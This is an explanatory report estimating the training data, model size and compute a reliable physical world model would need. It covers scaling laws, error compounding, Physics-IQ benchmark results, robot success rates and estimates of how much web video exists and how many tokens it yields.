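# How much data, model size and compute a reliable model of the physical world would need

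## What a physical world model is and how its scale is measured

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next states of an environment, usually given the actions taken in it. A physical world model does this for physical surroundings such as a kitchen, a road or a warehouse. For example, a person who sees a hand move toward a cup near the edge of a table expects the cup to slide, tip over the edge and fall if the hand pushes it, and to stay put if the hand stops short. A physical world model is a neural network that can make the same predictions after training on recordings, without a programmer writing the laws of motion into it.

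Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a small-scale model of reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives before acting. In the late 1960s, programmers built such models by hand for tabletops of toy blocks, but they could not extend the rules to realistic settings. The idea came back when neural networks began to learn approximations of their surroundings from experience.

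Researchers still disagree about what counts as a world model. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company in this field, describes it as something that enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own ...", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). In World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li instead divides the field by output into renderers, which produce pictures; simulators, which produce the underlying state of a scene; and planners, which produce actions.

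Li's essay also explains three older terms used in the technical definition. The state is the complete description of a scene at one moment, including the cup's position, speed and weight. An observation is the part of the state that reaches a camera or an eye. An action is what the agent does, here the push. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a transition function, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of each possible next state from the present state and the action. No camera records the full state, so in practice s stands for video frames or a compressed description of them. A full mug and an empty one can look alike from the side but respond differently to the same push, which is one reason the function returns probabilities instead of a single next state.

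### Video generators, action-conditioned simulators and latent predictors

A video generator turns a text prompt or a few opening frames into a clip. It can take a description of the cup and the hand and produce film that looks like a cup falling, but nobody controls what happens during the clip. Most current generators use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps. Generators are trained to produce whatever looks plausible next, so details drift. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives the example of a dog that loses its collar when it runs behind a love seat, which then turns into a sofa. Film-makers and architects use generators to visualise things, and World Labs reports that some robotics laboratories have used a trained generator as the starting point for a model that also handles actions.

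An action-conditioned simulator also takes a command at every step, such as a key press, a steering angle or a movement of a robot's gripper, and the next frame has to follow from it. A push from the left should send the cup to the right. Genie 4, which Google DeepMind unveiled on 27 October 2026, builds a scene frame by frame as the user moves through it with keyboard controls, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026). The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model* reports that it can keep the scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor. The uses are games, interactive teaching, and training and testing robots and self-driving cars. To build a simulator, developers usually need action-labelled data, which are recordings that include the commands or movements that caused what the camera recorded. *The World Model and Spatial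 Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) calls this the scarcest input in the field.

In a latent predictor, one network, the encoder, compresses each frame into an array of numbers (the "latent" description), and a second network predicts the next array instead of the next picture. The array must include the position and tilt of the cup but can omit the grain of the table top. A current example is RoboJEPA, a family of models from Meta trained on 23 public datasets of robots handling objects (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026, *RoboJEPA*). It receives the latent descriptions of past frames, the robot's actions and readings of the robot's pose, and it outputs the latent description of the next frame in a single pass.

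RoboJEPA is used mainly for planning. The researchers give the robot one photograph of the finished task. A search procedure generates many sequences of actions, RoboJEPA predicts where each would lead, and the robot starts the sequence whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph. To predict several steps ahead, the model uses its own outputs as inputs, a process called a rollout. Errors in one step carry into the next, so Zholus and colleagues also train the network on its own rollouts to limit how much errors accumulate.

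Skipping pixel generation makes planning much faster. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that planning with V-JEPA 2-AC, an earlier latent predictor from the same line of research, takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a comparable planner that generates pixels. The boundaries between the three kinds of model are loose. RoboJEPA takes actions as input, just as a simulator does, and its developers attached a separate decoder to turn its predictions into video, only to inspect them.

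### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

Three quantities measure the scale of these systems. A parameter is one adjustable number in a network, and the parameter count N is the model's size. RoboJEPA comes in sizes from 22 million to 8 billion parameters.

A token is the unit into which text or video is cut for a model, and D is the number of tokens used in training. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of 16.2 billion words, which came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Video has no such natural unit. A video tokenizer compresses video into tokens, and each token may cover a small square of one frame or a block that spans several frames. RoboJEPA's encoder cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so a frame of 240 by 320 pixels makes 300 tokens (15 × 20). The same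 view at 480 by 640 makes 1,200, which increases D fourfold even though the scene is the same.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, a single multiplication or addition. Training compute C is the total number of them in training, so it measures an amount of work and not a speed. Kaplan and colleagues derived a shortcut for it. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again, 4N. That makes 6N for every training token, and over the whole run:

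C ≈ 6ND

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × (2 × 10¹¹), or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The run that used the most compute in the RoboJEPA series took 9.5 × 10²² FLOP, about eight times as much.

Running the trained model takes only a forward pass, which is about 2N FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP here. If a frame is 300 tokens, predicting one frame takes about 6 × 10¹² FLOP, and a planner that predicts a thousand frames before it moves uses 6 × 10¹⁵. A diffusion generator runs a forward pass at every noise-removal step, so its compute grows in proportion to the number of steps. He and colleagues cite a method that cut one generator from 48 steps to 6 at competitive quality.

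The shortcut C ≈ 6ND leaves out attention, the operation by which a network compares each token with the others in view. This omission matters more for video than for text, because the compute attention needs grows with the number of tokens in view. By the formula in Kaplan and colleagues, attention takes at least as much compute as the 2N term once that number reaches twelve times the network's internal width. With their text window of 1,024 tokens, that happens only in networks less than about 85 numbers wide, far narrower than any large model. Eight time steps from two cameras at RoboJEPA's higher resolution make 19,200 tokens, which raises the threshold to 1,600, a realistic width. Zholus and colleagues avoid the problem by counting every operation in a training step. The shortcut is still the usual rule for rough estimates, but it will tend to underestimate the compute needed for long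 stretches of video.

### Scaling laws and the 20-token rule

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates prediction error to model size, data or compute. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data, record the error of each and look for a curve that passes through the results. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did this with more than 400 language models and used the form

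L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error, the second term is the penalty for a model of finite size, and the third is the penalty for finite training data. Both penalties are power laws, so each tenfold increase in N shrinks the size penalty by the same proportion. E is the irreducible error, which would remain however large the model and its training data became. For text, it should correspond to the real unpredictability of the next word. For the cup, it would include the path of each splinter and anything else the input does not determine. E also depends on how the researchers measure error. Zholus and colleagues measure the distance between predicted and actual latent descriptions, so their E is in different units from a language model's.

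*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original training runs, recovered from a published chart, and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The table applies these values, which hold only for text, to the worked example and some larger runs.

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Error (L) |
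|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.072 | 0.153 | 2.042 |
| 10 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.160 | 0.066 | 2.044 |
| 32 billion | 630 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.107 | 0.101 | 2.025 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

The three middle rows use the same amount of compute. Putting all of the extra compute into size, or all of it into data, leaves a higher error than dividing it between them. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute, and under this fit it is close to 20 tokens per parameter. The last row uses 100 times the compute of the first, but this removes only a little over half of the reducible error and does not lower the irreducible error of 1.8172.

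The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from research on text models. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model and dataset should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens (20 per parameter), using the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

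Even for text, estimates of the ratio initially conflicted. The fitted formula above was one of three methods in the 2022 work, and its original coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which disagreed with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting routine that had stopped too early, and their corrected fit gave about 20.

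Developers have since deliberately moved away from the rule, because it minimises training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is 2N operations per token. A company that expects heavy use will train a smaller model for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. As for video, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote only that they expected a similar trade-off in other kinds of data. The best ratio for video may still differ, since a token of video may hold much more or much less information than a token of text.

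### From reliability to compute

Estimating what a reliable physical world model would need starts with defining reliability, meaning how far ahead its predictions must hold, how often, and in what range of situations. These requirements determine what the training data must cover, and a video tokenizer converts the available hours of video into a token count, D. A scaling law, ideally one fitted to world models, gives the expected error for a given model size N and D. The same law can be solved for the N needed to reach a target error. N and D then determine the compute, which is about 6ND operations for training and 2N per token for running the model.

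A difference in an early assumption in this chain grows in later steps. Suppose two analysts start from the same footage and both apply 20 tokens per parameter, but one uses a tokenizer that produces ten times as many tokens per hour of footage. That analyst will estimate a model ten times as large and a training run that needs a hundred times as much compute.

This report examines the argument that enough data to train a reliable physical world model already exists, mostly as video. According to this argument, the obstacle is model size, because a model able to absorb that data would have to be far larger than today's language models.

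## What reliable prediction requires

Whether a prediction is reliable depends on the task, the horizon (how far ahead the prediction must hold) and the tolerated failure rate. The task determines how large an error counts as a failure.

A game needs predictions over a long horizon, but they don't have to be very precise. The scene has to respond to the controls and stay recognisable for minutes, but few players will notice if a crate lands half a metre from where a real one would have landed. If the scene becomes unrecognisable, the player can restart it.

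A robot hand may only have to predict a second or two ahead, but with far more precision. A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass, as Rivière and Denain (2026) note in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. Roboticists they interviewed put the success rate of warehouse picking robots at over 99%, possibly 99.9%, which is a rough guide to what commercial users accept.

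A self-driving car also needs to predict only a few seconds ahead. It can usually tolerate an error of 10 cm in another vehicle's position, but a larger one can kill. Suppose, for illustration, that a car updates its prediction ten times a second and its developer accepts one dangerous error in 10,000 hours of driving. The car makes 360 million predictions in that time, and only one may be dangerously wrong. Recordings offer little help with the dangerous cases. Collisions and near-misses are very rare in driving logs, according to *What data a world model needs to understand the physical world*, a page by Label Studio, which sells data-collection services.

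### How errors compound

Suppose each step of a rollout succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n steps succeed is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, a rollout of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the whole rollout to succeed 99% of the time, p has to be 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.9999, which allows about one failure in 10,000 steps. The allowed failure rate per step is approximately the failure rate tolerated for the whole rollout divided by the number of steps.

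| Success per step | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A per-step figure means little without the length of the step. Ten seconds of video is 100 steps at ten frames a second and 300 at thirty, although the physical problem is the same.

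The formula also applies only if one failure ruins the whole sequence. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. About five napkins were folded badly, and none affected the next one. If every fold had depended on the one before, the chance of folding all 850 successfully would have been about 0.6%.

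Errors in a real rollout are seldom independent. If the average success rate is 99% per step, the chance of a flawless 100-step rollout can be anything from 0 to 99%. It is zero if every rollout contains exactly one failure, and 99% if 1% of rollouts fail at every step and the rest are flawless. The second case could arise if the model is always wrong about one kind of cup and always right about the others. When errors cluster like this, trying again does not help much, since a second attempt with the same cup will probably fail too.

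Drift makes long rollouts worse than the formula predicts. The model trains on clean recorded frames, but in a rollout its inputs are its own imperfect outputs, so an early error makes later errors more likely. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.01% at the first step and rises by 0.01 percentage points at every step, to 1% at the hundredth. The chance of a flawless rollout is then about 60%, compared with 99% if the rate had stayed at 0.01%. *Neural Voxel Dynamics* (2026) reports that the performance of its latent predictor degrades beyond three seconds because of noise in the latent description. Some physical systems remove errors instead. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom, so a model that has the starting point slightly wrong can still predict where the marble stops.

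Re-planning after every action lets a robot succeed with a much less accurate model. The robot takes one action, looks at the result through its camera, and predicts again from the new frame. Errors in the predicted frames then don't carry over, so success depends on how many wrong actions the robot can recover from. If 1% of steps go wrong and the robot can recover from 99% of those, only one step in 10,000 ends the task, and a 100-step task succeeds about 99% of the time. The same model would succeed only 37% of the time if it had to predict all 100 steps in one unbroken rollout.

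Several robots in the Epoch AI review correct their mistakes as they work. A humanoid from the company Figure sometimes struggled with parcels on a conveyor belt but recovered, and a bedroom-tidying robot from Physical Intelligence often needs more than one try. Cooking is harder partly because the food keeps cooking while the robot corrects its mistake. Re-planning also has to be fast enough for the task. A planner that takes 16 seconds per action, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, cannot catch a falling cup. A robot stacking plates still has to predict several actions ahead, because a badly placed first plate may not bring the pile down until the fifth is added.

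### Chaos and hidden causes

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If the starting error is δ₀, then the error after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

until it becomes as large as the system allows. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Splashing water and balls that collide again and again are familiar examples. If the task tolerates an error of Δ, the prediction is useful until

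t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Making the starting measurement ten times more accurate adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to this horizon, however accurate the measurement already was. For example, with a tolerance of 10 cm and an assumed λ of 2 per second, a prediction with a starting error of 1 mm holds for 2.3 seconds. With a starting error of 0.1 mm it holds for about 3.5 seconds, and with 0.001 mm, a thousandfold improvement, it holds for only 5.8 seconds.

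Improving a model's accuracy extends how far ahead it can predict much more in a system without chaos than in a chaotic one. If a model is wrong by 1 cm per second about the speed of a puck sliding on ice, its predicted position is off by 10 cm after 10 seconds. With an error of 1 mm per second, the prediction takes 100 seconds to be off by the same distance.

More training data or a larger model can improve the learned law of motion and the estimate of the starting state, but neither can change λ. A new observation resets the error to δ₀, so chaos matters less for a robot that observes its surroundings every tenth of a second. Many tasks also do not need the chaotic detail. A warehouse robot that lifts a bag of sweets has to predict where the bag goes but can ignore the individual sweets. Where the detail does matter, a model can at best give the correct probability of each outcome.

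Physical events can vary from one repetition to the next. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 physical scenes twice each under the same conditions. On average, the areas of the picture that showed movement overlapped by 68% between the two takes, and by 54% when the researchers also compared the timing. They attribute the differences to chaotic motion, subtle changes in friction and variations in force.

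Friction poses a different kind of problem, that of hidden causes. A camera records only the effects of friction and mass on motion. A cup that starts to slide at speed v travels v²/(2μg) before it stops, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, it slides about 25 cm if μ is 0.2 and 17 cm if μ is 0.3. If the edge of the table is 20 cm away, the cup falls in the first case and stays on the table in the second, though the first frame may look identical in both. The motion is not chaotic, and a model can in principle work out μ from a single observation, such as the cup slowing down or responding to a small push from the robot, and use it from then on.

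Current models seem to capture weight and friction poorly. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the latent predictor V-JEPA 2 to judge generated clips and found that the predictor captured these properties only to a limited extent, which they attributed to limited training data.

Some evidence suggests that robots can do more with cameras alone than roboticists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenge tasks says he thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would need force sensors. Physical Intelligence did both with only cameras, using more demonstrations. However, Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on these challenges at around 52%. This shows that a robot can do such tasks without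 measuring force, but is far from showing that it can do them 99% of the time.

### Physics-IQ scores

Motamed and colleagues made their films for Physics-IQ, a benchmark they first published in January 2025. The 66 scenes cover solid mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism. They filmed each scene twice from three camera angles, producing 396 eight-second clips. In one scene, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes. In others, a kettlebell or a piece of paper drops onto a pillow. A model receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a text description, and has to generate the next five seconds.

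The score combines four comparisons with the real film. Three measure overlap, meaning the area where motion occurs in both films divided by the area where it occurs in either. One compares only where things move, another compares where and when, and the third compares where and how much. The fourth is the average squared difference between pixels. The researchers scale the result so that a second real take scores 100%.

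In the first tests, Google's VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5%, working from several frames. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0%, although its clips looked the most realistic. To measure realism, the researchers had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro pick out the generated clip from pairs of real and generated ones. It was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and between 74.8% and 86.9% of the time for the others. Realism and physics scores showed no significant correlation, though with eight entries only a very strong one would have been detectable. Sora also lost points for a reason unrelated to physics, because it often cut between shots despite instructions to keep the camera still, which the scoring penalises heavily.

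Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) later audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified*. Of the 198 clips used for testing, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement that was not part of the experiment. One description had a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but did not indicate its speed, and in a generated clip the ball stopped. The auditors rewrote the descriptions, removed the stray movement and changed the scoring so that every clip counts equally. On the revised benchmark, six recent generators scored between 25.3 and 34.8 from a single image.

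The audit also found that a commercial model's score can fall after release. On the original test with the original descriptions, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. Better descriptions raised the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. Outside researchers can use Sora 2 only through OpenAI's online service, so they cannot easily tell what changed.

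The highest scores have come from adding something to an existing generator. Yuan and colleagues used V-JEPA 2's predictions to steer MAGI-1, a 24-billion-parameter generator, as it produced 16 continuations of each scene, then kept the one that best matched those predictions. This raised the score from 55.2 to 62.0, or 62.6 in the official results of a 2025 competition, but took about 80 times as much computing time. Excluding ties, people judged the new clips more physically plausible than the old ones in 54.9% of comparisons. *Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (2026) raised the score of Wan 2.2, a 14-billion-parameter generator, from 38.3 to 44.9 by conditioning it on a sequence of events. *K2V* (2026) pairs the same generator with a planner that sets the state of the scene at chosen moments, and the generator fills in the motion between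 them.

| System | Input | Version of the test | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora (early 2025) | One image | Original | 10.0 | Motamed and colleagues |
| VideoPoet (early 2025) | Several frames | Original | 29.5 | Motamed and colleagues |
| MAGI-1 | One image | Original | 29.8 | Yuan and colleagues |
| MAGI-1 | Several frames | Original | 55.2 | Yuan and colleagues |
| MAGI-1 with search and steering | Several frames | Original | 62.6 | Yuan and colleagues |
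| Sora 2 with search | One image | Original | 46.4 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Grok Imagine Video | One image | Verified | 34.8 | Rädsch and colleagues |
| FLUX 3 (large) | One image | Verified | 51.1 | *K2V* |
| K2V with Wan 2.2 | One image | Verified | 55.0 | *K2V* |

Scores from the original and verified versions are not comparable, and the K2V figure comes from its own developers. In the two MAGI-1 rows without search, the model scores almost twice as high when it receives video instead of a still image, because video shows how fast things are already moving. Search and planning also raised scores without a larger generator, so better predictions don't always require a larger model.

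A score of 50 means, roughly, that the generated motion matches the real motion half as well as a second real take does. These scores are therefore not success rates and cannot be used as p in the formula pⁿ. Physics-IQ is also too small to certify a reliable model. Even a perfect result could not rule out a failure rate of 4.4%, because a model that fails that often would still get all 66 scenes right about one time in 20. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The benchmark also does not test whether a model predicts the consequences of an action, since nobody acts in the scenes after filming starts.

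Another recent paper, *Apple-π*, tested 11 models using 400 videos of ten tasks from classical mechanics and similarly concluded that video models remain "far from reliable" as simulators that follow physical laws.

### Where robots work unaided

Tests of robots measure success more directly, although they don't measure world models alone. Most of the robots that handle objects in the Epoch AI review use models with broad pretraining, and many of these models output actions directly. Only some robots, such as those of the company 1X, derive their actions from a video generator. Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation by how close robots are to doing them without human control. The table gives some of the success rates, many of which come from the companies themselves.

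| Task | Success rate | Rating of the wider task |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Production deployment |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | About 95% over one hour | Validated in lab |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Validated in lab |
| Folding harder items such as jeans | 75% | Validated in lab |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | Significant limits in lab |
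| Physical Intelligence's challenge tasks, including keys | About 52% on average | Significant limits in lab |

Robots are also in production use for underwater inspection and in pilot use for food delivery. Navigation is ahead of object handling because small errors in position rarely matter and the robot doesn't have to manage contact forces. Warehouse picking works because the operator can design the workspace to suit the robot. Robots have demonstrated only parts of furniture assembly and cooking.

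A robot's high success rate in one setting often does not carry over to another. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients with a 99% acceptance rate, but towels are nearly identical, unlike household laundry. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots still fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. Rivière and Denain consider the lack of transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck, ahead of speed.

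The best evidence of transfer in the review comes from bedroom tidying. Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from around 104 homes and tested it in other homes. It did almost as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test homes, although it often failed on the first try.

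## How much video exists and how many tokens it makes

Robots often fail with objects and rooms that were missing from their training data, and web video shows far more of both than any robotics laboratory could film. For two decades, people have uploaded footage of kitchens, roads, workshops and dropped cups. The argument that enough data already exists depends on how much of this video there is.

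### Estimates of the stock

Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated the stock of video twice. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) asked when developers of language models would run out of text. A later version of the paper, with figures for 2024, puts the text on the indexed web (the pages that search engines list) at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% confidence interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It puts web video at 1,350 trillion tokens but gives no interval.

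To convert video into tokens, the paper's appendix starts from YouTube's statement that users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or about 1 trillion seconds a year, and assumes ten years of uploads at that rate. It counts each second as one still image worth about 30 text tokens. That figure is the geometric mean of an earlier estimate of the least information an image carries, about 3 tokens, and the hundreds of tokens that image encoders often produce. To scale up from YouTube to the whole web, the appendix divides by 0.07, because YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic and the paper assumes it holds a similar share of the content.

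These steps don't actually lead to 1,350 trillion. Ten years at 500 hours a minute is 9.46 trillion seconds, which at 30 tokens a second makes 284 trillion tokens for YouTube and about 4,050 trillion for the web. The published figure fits a rate of 10 tokens a second instead:

9.46 trillion × 10 / 0.07 ≈ 1,350 trillion

So either the stated rate or the published total is off by a factor of three.

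Epoch AI made a new estimate in a 2024 analysis of what could limit AI training by 2030. It started from a count of about 14 billion YouTube videos averaging 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds in all. Epoch AI rounded this up to 10 trillion seconds (2.8 billion hours) for the whole internet, arguing that the total is probably not much greater because YouTube already makes up 7% of traffic. Villalobos and colleagues had used the same 7% to estimate that the internet holds 14 times as much video as YouTube. The two analyses roughly agree on how much video YouTube holds, but the earlier estimate for the whole internet is much higher, at about 38 billion hours. Both rely on traffic, which is a poor guide to the amount of video that exists, because a two-hour film streamed by a million people adds a great deal to traffic but only two hours to that amount.

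The 2024 analysis estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available for training by 2030 (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). This 80% confidence interval covers text, images and video, and counts repeated use of the same data. To illustrate the top of the range, the analysis starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. If that stock doubles by 2030 and filtering removes 80% of it, 2.4 quadrillion distinct tokens remain. Training on them ten times brings the total to 24 quadrillion.

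Both estimates are two years old. At 500 hours of uploads a minute, YouTube alone has since added about 2 trillion seconds, a fifth of the 2024 total, so the estimates' age matters less than their assumptions. Newer figures cover what individual developers have collected, not the web as a whole. The chip company NVIDIA started with 3 billion raw videos for its world model *Cosmos 3* (2026). If these were as long as the average YouTube video, they would come to about 510 million hours, nearly a fifth of the 2024 total of 2.8 billion hours.

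People could also record much more video. Villalobos and colleagues note that manufacturers made 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded for a year, they would produce 2 × 10¹⁷ seconds of video, more than a thousand times the existing stock.

### Tokens in an hour of video

Both estimates are in text-equivalent tokens, the amount of text that would carry the same information as the video. A world model trains on the tokens from its own video tokenizer, and there are usually far more of these.

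For example, take an hour of 720p video (1,280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames a second, and a tokenizer with 8×16×16 compression, one of the settings NVIDIA offers. Each token covers 8 frames and a square of 16 by 16 pixels. A frame divides into 80 × 45 = 3,600 squares and a second into three groups of 8 frames, so a second makes 10,800 tokens and an hour makes

10,800 × 3,600 ≈ 39 million tokens

A much coarser method keeps one frame a second and uses about 260 tokens for each, close to the 255 tokens that OpenAI billed in 2024 for GPT-4o to process an image of 512 by 512 pixels. The same hour then makes 260 × 3,600 = 936,000 tokens, about 42 times fewer. That may be enough to follow a recipe, but a cup falls from a table 75 cm high in about 0.4 seconds, so the whole fall can happen between two frames.

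The table applies several rates to one hour of video and to the 10 trillion seconds in the 2024 analysis. The rows with a compression setting are for 720p video at 24 frames a second.

| Way of counting | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | Tokens in 10 trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, lower bound | 2 | 7,200 | 20 trillion |
| Rate that fits the 1,350 trillion figure | 10 | 36,000 | 100 trillion |
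| Epoch AI, central guess | 22 | 79,200 | 220 trillion |
| One frame a second | 260 | 936,000 | 2,600 trillion |
| 8×16×16 compression | 10,800 | 39 million | 108,000 trillion |
| 4×8×8 compression | 86,400 | 311 million | 864,000 trillion |

Every row covers the same footage, yet the highest token count is 43,200 times the lowest. A token count for video is therefore nearly meaningless without the rate.

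Epoch AI estimates that a second of video counts as between 2 and 290 tokens, a range it calls "an extremely rough guess". The lower bound assumes that a second of video is about as useful as the words someone could say in it. This makes sense for a language model, but a physical world model has to learn from the motion. A silent film of someone stacking plates is therefore more useful to it than the lower bound suggests, and a filmed lecture is less useful.

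Coarser tokenizers reduce the compute needed for training but lose detail. NVIDIA's technical paper on the first Cosmos models, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), reports tests in which researchers compressed and then reconstructed videos. In one series of tokenizers, moving from 4×8×8 to 8×16×16 compression produced an eighth as many tokens and roughly doubled the average squared error per pixel. The heavier compression sometimes distorted the picture, so the researchers trained a separate network with 7 billion parameters to clean it up. Such a network can make a blurred cup look sharp again, but it can't reliably recover the cup's exact tilt if the tokens no longer record it.

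### NVIDIA's 9,000 trillion tokens

NVIDIA trained its Cosmos models on 9,000 trillion tokens from 20 million hours of video, Ming-Yu Liu of NVIDIA wrote in *NVIDIA Makes Cosmos World Foundation Models Openly Available* at their launch in January 2025. That token count is almost seven times the 1,350 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for all video on the web. Yet 20 million hours is only 0.7% of even the lower estimate of web video, 2.8 billion hours.

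Most of the discrepancy comes from the number of tokens counted per second of video. NVIDIA's figure works out at 450 million tokens an hour, or 125,000 a second, while the 1,350 trillion figure is based on 10 a second.

Even so, the models almost certainly did not train on 9,000 trillion tokens. The technical paper confirms the 20 million hours of raw video, but NVIDIA cut and filtered this to about 100 million clips of 2 to 60 seconds for the main training stage. At 60 seconds each, the clips would total 1.7 million hours. At 720p, its diffusion models use 56,320 tokens for 121 frames, or about 40 million tokens an hour at 24 frames a second. The clips therefore make at most about 67 trillion tokens, and a model would have to train on all of them more than 130 times to reach 9,000 trillion.

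NVIDIA also used too little compute to train on 9,000 trillion tokens. It trained all the models in the paper on 10,000 H100 chips over three months. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the cluster could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, and in practice much less. By the 6ND rule, one pass over 9,000 trillion tokens would take 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for even the smallest main model, which has 4 billion parameters.

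The figure makes more sense as a count of the raw footage, before filtering, with a finer tokenizer. At 4×8×8 compression, an hour of 720p video makes 311 million tokens. The raw footage ranged from 720p to 4K, so an average of 450 million tokens per hour is plausible.

NVIDIA gives a figure of only 20 trillion tokens for Cosmos 3, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). That is 1/450 of the figure for the first Cosmos, although the newer model trained on more clips. The 20 trillion tokens cover 400 million real and synthetic videos, nearly a billion images, sound, text and action data. Even if all the tokens came from video, they would average 50,000 per video, about as many as the first Cosmos produced from five seconds of 720p video. The figure looks like a count of the tokens the model processed in training, which is the D in a scaling law.

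### What shrinks the usable part

Much web video is unsuitable for training a world model as it stands, partly because it has been edited. NVIDIA's Cosmos researchers give the example of a video that cuts from two people talking in a New York kitchen to lions chasing zebra in Africa. A model that trains across the cut learns that one scene can turn into the other. The researchers therefore split videos at cuts, but cut-detection software makes mistakes. Their preferred detector found 95% of the cuts in a BBC nature series. On ClipShots, a harder test set, it found 77%, and 31% of the cuts it reported were not real. The researchers also discarded shots under 2 seconds and divided those over 60 seconds, so no clip in the dataset shows more than a minute of continuous events.

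Static scenes also reduce the amount of usable video. A fixed shot of a wall or a still photograph set to music may last for hours but contains almost no motion to learn from. The Cosmos researchers removed such clips, along with those with jerky hand-held camera movement. They also removed the 15% of clips with the worst picture quality, clips with a lot of added text, and whole categories such as cartoons and video-game footage, where objects may not move as real ones do.

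Some of the video is also duplicated, because people re-upload popular videos and many separate videos show nearly the same thing. To find duplicates, the researchers represented each clip as a list of numbers describing its content, sorted the clips into 10,000 groups, and compared clips within each group. They kept the highest-resolution version of each set of duplicates, which removed about 30% of the training data.

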